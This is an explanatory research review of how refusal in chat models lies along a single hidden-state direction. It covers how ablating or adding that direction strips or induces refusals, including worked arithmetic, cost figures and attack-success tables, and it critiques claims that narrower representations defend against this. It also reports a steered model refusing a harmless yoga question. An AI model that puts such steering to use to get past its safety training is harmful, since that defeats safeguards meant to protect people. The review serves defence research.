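# Linear directions in hidden states as a way past refusal, and whether lower-dimensional representations block it

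## Background: hidden states, concept directions and refusal

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and developers train most such models to refuse requests for help with causing harm. The model represents each token internally as a long vector of numbers. In many models, refusing and complying differ mostly along one direction in the space of those vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. Deleting it stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, attribute this weakness to the length of the vectors. They argue that long vectors make a model vulnerable to the attack, and that reducing the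 number of dimensions in its representations protects it.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector of D numbers, the token's embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vectors of all the tokens and adds the result back. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, which many papers call an activation, and D is the hidden width. If x is a token's hidden state at the start of a layer, the layer makes two additions:

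x̃ = x + Attention(x and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Only attention carries information from one token to another.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. A component that layer 5 adds along some direction remains available to layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. Layers also read and write through matrices, so rotating the whole space and the matrices to match would produce an equivalent model. No single coordinate therefore has a privileged meaning, which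 is why researchers look for concepts as directions.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and each earlier token's key, divides by the square root of the number of coordinates in a key, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. The head uses them to average the values, which carry that information, then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

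According to Elhage and colleagues, attention heads commonly have 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used throughout this literature, has a hidden width of 4,096 and 32 heads per layer, so each query and key has 128 coordinates.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Whether a reply opens with an apology or an answer therefore depends on everything the layers have added to that hidden state.

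Developers usually train a model to refuse late in the process. They first train it to predict the next token over a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Safety training comes next, and Teo and colleagues list its usual stages: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards the kinds of replies that human raters prefer), and direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model). According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training text before teaching the models to refuse. Filtering keeps some knowledge out of a model, while refusal training mostly leaves the knowledge in place and changes which requests the model answers. This is why Arditi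 and colleagues could bring harmful answers back without showing the models any examples of them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than chat models. In 2013, researchers working on word vectors noticed that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed vector stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, and found that a large share of them assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

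The hypothesis is false if it covers every feature a network uses, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. But hardly anything could refute a version that covers only some features, so Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. They cite a small model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers fitted linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict some property of the input, to the model's hidden states. Probes for black against white discs were right 62–75% of the time. When only the labels were changed, to "mine" against "yours", accuracy reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. Likewise, if a probe for harmfulness fails in a small model, the concept might not be linear there, or the researchers might just have chosen the wrong labels.

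Lee and colleagues point out that the main proofs of linearity cover only the last layer, while steering also changes hidden states in the middle of the network.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis into two statements that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means that a hidden state is a weighted sum of concept directions, so adding more of a direction raises the value of its concept. Linear accessibility means that a probe can recover that value with a dot product. They prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions. The vector used to read a concept can also differ from the vector used to write it, because a good probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of all the other concepts and can do so while pointing well away from its own concept's direction. High probe accuracy is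 therefore some evidence that a model encodes harmfulness, but it does not show that moving the hidden state along the probe's vector would change the model's behavior.

### Adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to estimate a concept direction is to compare two averages. Researchers record hidden states at the same place in the model for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and compute the difference in means:

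r = (mean hidden state on harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state on harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector, r̂. If adding r causes refusals and removing it stops them, r̂ is called a refusal direction. The name describes the direction's effect on the model's behavior, and Arditi and colleagues leave open whether their directions represent refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name.

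Two operations on a hidden state x matter here. Direction addition is

x′ = x + r

and direction ablation is

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along r̂. Ablation subtracts that component and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Adding r to a hidden state pushes it towards refusal, and adding a negative multiple of r pushes it away. A steering attack bypasses refusal by ablating r̂ or by adding a negative multiple of r.

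A toy model with a hidden width of three shows the arithmetic.

| Prompt set | Hidden state | Component along r̂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | (4, 4, 3) | 6 |
| Harmful | (4, −1, 1) | 3 |
| Harmful | (1, 3, 2) | 3 |
| Harmless | (1, 0, −1) | 0 |
| Harmless | (0, 3, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless | (2, 0, 1) | 2 |

The harmful points average (3, 2, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 1, 0). The difference in means is r = (2, 1, 2), its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and r̂ = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). No single coordinate separates the two sets. The third comes closest, but the value 1 occurs in both. The projection onto r̂ is at least 3 for every harmful point and at most 2 for every harmless point, so the sets are linearly separable, with a flat boundary at 2.5 dividing them.

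The harmful point (4, 4, 3) has a component of (8 + 4 + 6)/3 = 6 along r̂. Ablation subtracts 6r̂ = (4, 2, 4) and leaves (0, 2, −1), which has no component along r̂. Subtracting r once would instead give (2, 3, 1), which has a component of 3 and is still on the harmful side. Adding r to the harmless point (1, 0, −1) gives (3, 1, 1), which moves it across the boundary to the harmful side.

Ablating all six points gives both sets the same mean, (1/3, 2/3, −2/3). A flat boundary cannot separate two sets with the same mean, so the sets are no longer linearly separable, although every point keeps its position in the two remaining dimensions.

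Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that the effect of adding r depends on its length, while the effect of ablating r depends only on the line it lies along. Doubling the length of r therefore doubles the shift that addition produces but leaves ablation unchanged. Arditi and colleagues found that both operations worked, and took both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. However, a finding about one operation does not necessarily apply to the other, and a defence could in principle weaken addition without affecting ablation.

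### What "dimension" can mean

The dispute over Teo and colleagues' proposal depends on the distinction between three quantities, all called "dimension": the hidden width, the number of dimensions a concept occupies within that width, and the rank of a map inside the model.

Hidden width is a design choice and is only loosely related to model size. The two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters, but both have a width of 2,880. Among the 18 models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Mistral 7B and the 46.7-billion-parameter Mixtral share a width of 4,096, while Gemma 9B, at 3,584, is wider than the larger OpenAI model. The OpenAI models and Mixtral are mixture-of-experts designs, in which most parameters are in alternative MLPs and each token passes through only a few of them. In ordinary model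 families, width does grow with size, along with many other properties. Llama 70B is twice as wide as Llama 8B (8,192 against 4,096) but also has 80 layers instead of 32, so a comparison between them cannot by itself show that width made the difference.

A concept can occupy one dimension or several. Yao and colleagues stress that "linear" does not imply "one-dimensional". For example, the circle of weekdays lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and no single direction in that subspace can represent it. A concept's dimension does not depend on the model's width, so a one-dimensional concept can sit in a space of 500 dimensions or of 8,000. A model with a width of 4,096 is also not limited to 4,096 concepts. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k out of m features are active in any one input, a width of the order of k² log m is enough to store all m features and read each of them with a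 linear probe. Going from a million features to a trillion doubles log m, so for the same k, the width given by this formula only doubles.

The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. In the undefended Llama 2 7B, each attention head maps a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to a query of 128, so this map already has rank at most 128. Ablating a direction is also a linear map, with rank D − 1. Teo and colleagues' defences reduce the rank of selected maps. One design compresses the queries and keys of chosen heads, and the other passes the residual stream through a narrow layer and then widens it again. The residual stream keeps all D coordinates in both designs.

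The toy model shows that whether a refusal direction survives depends on which dimensions a defender removes, not just how many. If the defender removes the third coordinate, the difference in means becomes (2, 1). It still separates harmful from harmless points, though the gap between the sets shrinks from 1 to about 0.45. If the defender instead removes the dimension along r̂, the separation disappears, even though both maps have rank two.

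### Who can mount the attack

To add or remove a direction, an attacker needs white-box access, meaning they can change the hidden states while the model runs or edit the weights to make the same change permanent. Users of a hosted chat service can only send and receive text, so they can do neither. Prompts that persuade a model not to refuse are a separate problem. The risk therefore applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to closed models whose weights someone has stolen.

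Open-weight models account for a large part of that exposure. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in capability by less than a year, and that people had already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. OpenAI acknowledges that once it releases a model's weights, it cannot add protections or revoke access.

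Fine-tuning on harmful examples also undoes refusals, so this exposure does not depend on steering. Arditi and colleagues judged that their steering method makes bypassing refusal only marginally easier, although it is cheaper than fine-tuning. Applying it to a 70-billion-parameter model took less than $5 of computing. A defence that blocks steering but not fine-tuning requires somewhat more effort from a determined attacker, and its value depends on how much more. The harder test for any defence is an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works and adjusts to it.

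### Counting refusals

Arditi and colleagues measure success with two scores, and Teo and colleagues adopt both. The refusal score is the share of responses that contain a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that a separate classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, labels safe. On harmful requests, a well-aligned model should score near 1 on both. On harmless requests, a high refusal score indicates over-refusal.

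Phrase matching can misclassify replies in both directions. It counts a reply that apologises and then supplies the harmful content as a refusal, and it counts a reply that declines in unusual words or collapses into nonsense as compliance. These errors are common enough to matter. Teo and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 7B that had received extra fine-tuning but no reduction in dimension, and it scored 0.55 for refusal and 0.35 for safety. If 55% of the responses contained a refusal phrase and 65% were unsafe, at least 20% were both. The original Llama 2 7B scored 0.03 and 0.14 under the same attack, so at least 11% of its responses were judged safe but contained no refusal phrase.

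The safety score is also flawed, because gibberish is usually harmless and so scores as safe. Both scores are hard to interpret without a check that the text is coherent. Both papers' main tests use only 100 harmful prompts, so the sampling error is about 0.05 for a score in the middle of the range, and small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

### The two claims

Teo and colleagues' first claim is that wider models are easier to steer past refusal. Their argument requires both that greater width makes abstract concepts such as harmfulness more linear and that this added linearity makes steering attacks work better. Probes provide evidence only about the first step. Attacks on models of different sizes provide evidence about the second, but those models also differ in depth, training data and parameter count, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate.

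Their second claim is that fewer dimensions protect a model. This requires a model with compressed representations to lose the direction an attacker would use, keep refusing harmful requests, and still answer harmless ones. Either claim could be true without the other. A compressed model might resist steering even if width has nothing to do with vulnerability, perhaps because of the fine-tuning that comes with compression. Or width might matter a great deal, but compressing the queries and keys of a few heads might not help because the residual stream would stay just as wide.

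## Observations: is safety more linearly represented in wider models?

Teo and colleagues start from the claim that abstract concepts are represented more linearly as hidden states gain dimensions. In the best recent data, larger models separate harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly, but the data don't show that width is the cause. Teo and colleagues did compare models of different widths, but they measured how linearly the models represent emotion, not safety.

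### Emotion in models of different widths

In their first study, Teo and colleagues ran two sets of prompts through Qwen 0.5B, GPT-XL, Qwen 7B and Llama 2 7B. One set described happy situations, such as an invitation from a crush, and the other described unhappy ones, such as a friend who fails to turn up. They plotted hidden states from the third and last layers on two principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. The calculation ignores the labels, and researchers color the points by label afterwards. If the two colors form separate clusters, the concept is one of the main ways in which the hidden states differ.

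At the third layer, the colors were mixed in all four models. At the last layer, they formed separate clusters in the two 7B models, which have more than 3,000 dimensions, and overlapped heavily in the two smaller ones. With only four models, the threshold could lie anywhere between the width of the wider small model and that of the narrower 7B model. Width is also not enough by itself, because Llama 2 7B is equally wide at every layer, but the colors separate only after later layers have processed the prompt.

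In the second study, Teo and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state at the last layer to predict whether a prompt was positive or negative. They tested each probe on emotions held out of its training. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in models with fewer.

Neither study isolates width, because the models also differ in family, training text, parameter count and depth.

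Teo and colleagues chose emotion because some of the small models had no safety-trained version, and they considered it about as abstract as safety. However, a model does not need safety training to represent harmfulness. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares three base models with their safety-trained versions by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Probes scored 0.907–0.944 on the base models and 0.946–0.976 on the safety-trained ones. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), also describes evidence that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pretraining. So Teo and colleagues could have compared harmfulness directly in small base models. They come closest in an appendix, which describes the separation between harmful and harmless prompts as weaker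 in the safety-trained Qwen2 0.5B than in Llama 2 7B.

Plots on two components can also miss a real separation. Suppose harmful and harmless hidden states differ by 2 units along one direction but vary by 10 units along two others, because the prompts differ in topic and length. The first two components will follow topic and length, and the plot will show a single mixed cloud. Something similar happened with Gemma 1.1 7B, a safety-trained model that refused 92% of harmful requests when not under attack. Its harmful and harmless prompts overlapped on two components, which seemed to contradict the theory, but when Teo and colleagues added a third component, a flat plane divided the two sets.

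They do not report the same check for the small models in the emotion comparison, so those models may also have a linear emotion direction that does not show up in two components. The probe results are some evidence against this, because the probes could use every direction and still did worse on the narrower models.

### When some direction always separates the data

A linear boundary in D dimensions has D + 1 adjustable numbers, one weight per coordinate and an offset. Requiring the linear function that defines it to take chosen values at n points gives n linear equations in D + 1 unknowns. If n is at most D + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for any chosen values, so a linear boundary can split the points into any two groups. On a sheet of paper, for example, a straight line can split three points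 in any way unless they lie on a line. With four points at the corners of a square, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other.

At a width of 4,096, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts, even if the labels are random. For 2,500 randomly labelled prompts, a separating boundary always exists at this width but almost never at 896, the width of Qwen2.5 0.5B. Someone who only checked whether the training prompts were separable would conclude that the wider model represents these meaningless labels better.

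The difference in means has a similar problem. Suppose hidden states were pure noise, with independent coordinates of variance 1, and we split 200 prompts at random into two sets of 100. Projected onto the difference in means, the two sets' averages would lie about √(2D/100) standard deviations apart:

- D = 896: about 4 standard deviations
- D = 4,096: about 9 standard deviations

The gap would disappear on new prompts. The effect should be smaller in real hidden states, because their coordinates are correlated, but it still tends to make wider models look more linear than they are.

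Separable training sets are common. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on probing methods, reports that a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Some of this separability must reflect real concepts, but we can't tell how much from the count alone.

Teo and colleagues' studies largely avoid this problem. Principal components are computed without the labels, and a plane in three dimensions can rarely separate a large set of randomly labelled points by label. Teo and colleagues also scored their probes on held-out prompts, where a boundary fitted to noise would do no better than chance.

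However, a probe can do well on a held-out test even if it has learned the wrong thing. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which linear probes scored well on control tasks with random labels. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32, but differences in task format explained all of that accuracy.

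Safety datasets are especially prone to such shortcuts. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested 14 public datasets with a classifier given only which words and word pairs each text contained. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. A probe could therefore appear to detect harm while responding to words like "steal".

Models are also hard to compare when their probes all score near the maximum. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) probed a single model for 164 concepts at many points in its training. Median accuracy was 0.653 with random weights, before any training, and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint tested, after which it hardly changed. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's score depends on the number of examples and on how many of them carry the relevant signal, as well as on the model. A fair comparison across widths needs hard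 examples, and far more of them than the hidden state has dimensions.

### Linear structure and model size

The idea that linear structure emerges with scale predates Teo and colleagues' paper. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted the hidden states of three Llama 2 models on simple true and false statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones within each type, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on "larger" statements would have misclassified "smaller" ones. In the 70B model, a single direction separated true from false statements of both types.

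All three models belong to one family, which removes one confound. But Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression inside the 13B model. Statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally along a shared direction. Width is the same in every layer, so extra processing can evidently produce this kind of change without extra width.

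Teo and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues for the view that only large models have linear structure. Park and colleagues' formal definition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates, sets no minimum width. It requires, among other things, that adding a direction to the final hidden state makes the concept more probable in the output.

The most informative data on safety come from Wu and Wei (University of Washington and Anthropic). To prevent the word shortcut, they built six datasets of minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair consists of a harmful request for a printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes and a harmless request for one that makes stage money. They probed 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, training the probes on up to a million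 labelled examples and testing them on 36,000 others.

Probe error, which they define as 1 − AUROC, fell steadily with size on every task and in every family. It followed a power law,

E = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For general harm in the Qwen2.5 family, α was 0.41, so each doubling of size cut the error by about a quarter. Their main probe reads all layers at every token. A simpler probe, closer to Teo and colleagues', reads one layer at the last token, and its error fell in all 30 combinations of task and family too.

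| Qwen2.5 model | Hidden width | Layers | Labels needed for error of 0.10 | Labels needed for error of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 560,000 | not reached |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 7,100 | not reached |
| 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 920 | 19,000 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 460 | 5,500 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 350 | 2,300 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 120 | 790 |

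These figures are for general harm and the main probe. The probe needs fewer labels in wider models. Spare dimensions cannot explain this trend, because a wider model gives the probe more weights to fit, which should raise the number of labels it needs.

The last column also suggests how a threshold like Teo and colleagues' might arise from gradual improvement. The lowest error each model reaches follows a smooth curve as width increases, to within 0.012. But only models at least 2,048 wide reach an error of 0.05, so with that target the improvement looks like a sudden change at about 2,000 dimensions.

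It is harder to say whether width drives the improvement. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, but the 32B model needs less than half as many labels to reach an error of 0.05, so something other than width helps. (The result was mixed on true and false statements, where the 32B model needed more labels for two of the three targets that both models reached.) Depth doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because among pairs of models with the same number of layers, the larger model's error was about 30% lower on average.

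Wu and Wei also tried to predict the error of models they had left out of the fit. Their predictions were typically off by 0.216 on a log scale using parameter count, 0.219 using hidden width and 0.295 using the number of layers. The difference between the first two is too small to favor either. Teo and colleagues' claim about width is therefore still possible, but it is no better supported than the simpler claim that bigger models represent harm more clearly. Separating the two claims would require training models on the same data with the same number of parameters but different widths.

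Results from another model family fit a threshold better. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether probes can recover which items a prompt paired together in the Pythia models, which share their training data. Accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 from one billion up, with little further gain from size. Pythia 1B is twice as wide as Pythia 410M (2,048 against 1,024) but has 16 layers instead of 24, so extra depth cannot explain the increase in accuracy. However, Pythia 1B also has more than twice the parameters, so width may not be the cause, and tracking pairs of items is very different from judging harm.

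*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that the weights behind harmful answers become easier to separate from those behind useful abilities in larger models and after safety training. This finding is about weights, which could become more separable without harmful and harmless prompts lying further apart in the model's hidden states.

### Separability and refusal across languages

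Teo and colleagues treat linear separability mainly as a weakness that attackers exploit, but work on languages suggests that it also helps models refuse. Models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages (those with little training text) that they refuse in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) attributes this to poor separation. Harmful and harmless prompts lay closer together in low-resource languages than in English, and the size of this difference correlated strongly with the success rate of attacks. Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to close the gap with English reduced attack success in those languages to near zero.

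A model has the same width in Swahili as in English, so width can't explain these differences in separation. The most plausible cause is training data. The training result is stronger evidence than the correlation, although training meant to change separation can also change other things.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, dispute the explanation. They tested three models in 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. They then computed a difference in means from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. The scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages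 scored lower, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

The two findings conflict less than the titles suggest. The ICML paper measures the distance between harmful and harmless prompts, which can shrink while AUROC stays high because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, shows both patterns. Clusters of harmful and harmless prompts become less distinct as language resources decrease, but a linear readout still detects harm in all but the lowest-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also finds only a weak connection between prompts in low-resource languages and the geometry of safety in English, though it describes its evidence as correlational.

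Aziz and colleagues also added the high-resource direction to the hidden states. This restored many refusals, but prompts in lower-resource languages needed a larger multiple of the direction before refusals peaked. This suggests that a model refuses only when its hidden states lie far enough along the direction, and that ranking prompts correctly is not enough. A defence that shrinks the distance between harmful and harmless prompts could therefore weaken refusal as well as steering. Teo and colleagues' defences carry that risk, since probes for harmfulness were less accurate on their compressed models.

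## Interventions: does removing a direction work better on larger models?

Steering attacks work on chat models of very different sizes, but there is little evidence that they work better on wider ones. The narrowest model that Teo and colleagues attacked lost almost all its refusals. In the two model families measured at three sizes, the attack works about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, or less well.

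### The original experiment

Arditi and colleagues used 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and hidden widths from 2,048 to 8,192. For each model they computed the difference in means at several places in the network and kept the vector that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

To test ablation, they gave the models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with and without r̂ removed from the hidden states throughout the model. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating r̂ lowered both the refusal and safety scores, so the models had stopped apologising and were also writing content that the classifier judged unsafe. To test addition, they added r while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to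 list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Each test's result makes an alternative explanation of the other less plausible. Adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, which would be unlikely if ablation stopped refusals simply by damaging the model. Ablating the vector also stops ordinary refusals, which it would not do if addition triggered refusals by a route the model does not normally use.

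The attack does little harm to a model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights so that no layer could write along r̂, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating it while the model runs. They then gave the edited models standard tests. For the largest model in each family, scores on general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K) changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and sometimes rose. But all five models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

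Ablation did not tend to harm narrower models more, even though one direction is a larger share of 3,072 dimensions than of 8,192. Gemma 7B, the narrowest of the five at 3,072, changed by at most 0.7 points on the three general tests. The largest drop on those tests was 1.4 points, in Yi 34B, which has a width of 7,168.

Arditi and colleagues also found that an attack made only through the prompt can suppress the refusal direction. The attack adds an adversarial suffix, a string of text usually meaningless to people, to a harmful request so that the model answers it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix suppressed the direction until the final token's hidden state looked much like that of a harmless request, while a random suffix of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. This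 supports the claim that the direction controls refusal in normal operation, although the evidence comes from one suffix and one model.

### Hidden width and vulnerability

Teo and colleagues expect larger models to be more vulnerable, and call this the "Paradox of Linear Separability". Their tests of the addition attack allow a rough check of this. They steered each model away from refusal on harmful requests and towards refusal on harmless ones.

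| Model | Hidden width | Refusal score on harmful requests, no attack | Refusal score on harmful requests, attacked | Safety score on harmful requests, attacked | Refusal score on harmless requests, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 896 | not reported | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 3,072 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3,584 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
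| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Among the three 7B models, the wider ones refused fewer harmful requests under attack, which fits the claim. But the order changes with the test. On two other sets of harmful requests, Qwen2 7B refused slightly less often than Llama 2 7B (0.12 against 0.14, and 0.01 against 0.08). Under ablation on the original set, the scores were 0.00 for Qwen2, 0.07 for Llama 2 and 0.14 for Gemma. Gemma is consistently the hardest of the three to steer by addition, but ablation removes most of its refusals. The three models come from different developers, so their safety training could easily explain the differences.

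Qwen2 0.5B refused only 1% of harmful requests when attacked, although by Teo and colleagues' argument it should be the hardest of the four models to attack. It is less than a quarter as wide as Llama 2 7B and separates harmful from harmless prompts less clearly.

Without Qwen2 0.5B's score before the attack, we can't tell how many refusals the attack removed. If the model already refused only half of the harmful requests, for instance, there were fewer refusals to remove than in Llama 2. However, the model refused 91% of harmless requests when steered toward refusal, so it can refuse, and the direction controls whether it does. Its safety score of 0.27 means 73% of its responses to harmful requests were judged unsafe, so the low refusal score does not just reflect gibberish.

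These numbers also can't show whether Qwen2 0.5B is more or less vulnerable than Llama 2 7B, because a refusal score cannot go below zero. They show only that Qwen2's narrower hidden states did not protect it. A more sensitive test would measure how strong the intervention must be to eliminate half of each model's refusals.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, provide a larger set of models. Their benchmark of defences also includes eight undefended models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They ablated the refusal direction in each of these and used a classifier to score how far the model complied with forbidden requests, from 0 to 1.

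| Undefended model | Hidden width | Harm score after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,048 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5,120 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 5,120 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 0.65 |

Width is a poor predictor of harm in these eight models. The rank correlation is about 0.14 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order), which is negligible for a sample this small. The three models with a width of 5,120 have harm scores from 0.10 to 0.65, which covers most of the range. The two most vulnerable models are both in the middle of the table.

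OLMo 2 is the only family with two sizes in the table, and its larger model scored higher under ablation, as Teo and colleagues would predict. But a stronger attack in the same benchmark reversed that order and raised harm above 0.8 in seven of the eight models, including Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4. Those two therefore scored low under ablation more because the attack was weak than because the models are safe.

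Harm scores in the benchmark also depend on how the direction is estimated. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues took the hidden states from each of five tokens in turn, and harm ranged from 0.29 to 0.76. Four of the other seven models have scores within that range, so much of the difference between two models in the table could come from how well the estimation method suits each of them. Harm scores without the attack would also help in comparing the models, but Brugere and colleagues give only one, 0.08 for Llama 3.2 1B.

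### Different sizes within one family

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in three sizes of Llama 2 and three of Qwen, and tested them on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. They used a classifier to check whether each response carried out the request. They ran the test with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message.

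| Model | Hidden width | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 4,096 | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The two families have the same three widths, so they are easy to compare. In Llama 2, the attack worked less well on the two larger models, with or without the system prompt. The drop from 79.9% to 62.9% is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. In Qwen, the differences between sizes are small enough to be due to chance. Neither family shows the rise that Teo and colleagues expect, although Qwen's success rates are so high that a small rise would be hard to detect.

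The results without the system prompt measure the threat better, since anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out. With their system prompts, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B have results that differ by more than 50 percentage points despite having the same width, so something besides width can matter a lot. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording does not fully explain the gap, and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

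Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested addition on the same three Llama 2 models. Each question contained a request, often a harmful one, and offered two replies, one refusing and one complying. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two replies to get a steering vector, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states and measured how much the model's preference for the refusing reply changed. The largest change they could produce shrank as the models grew. They summarised it with a curve,

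y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model.

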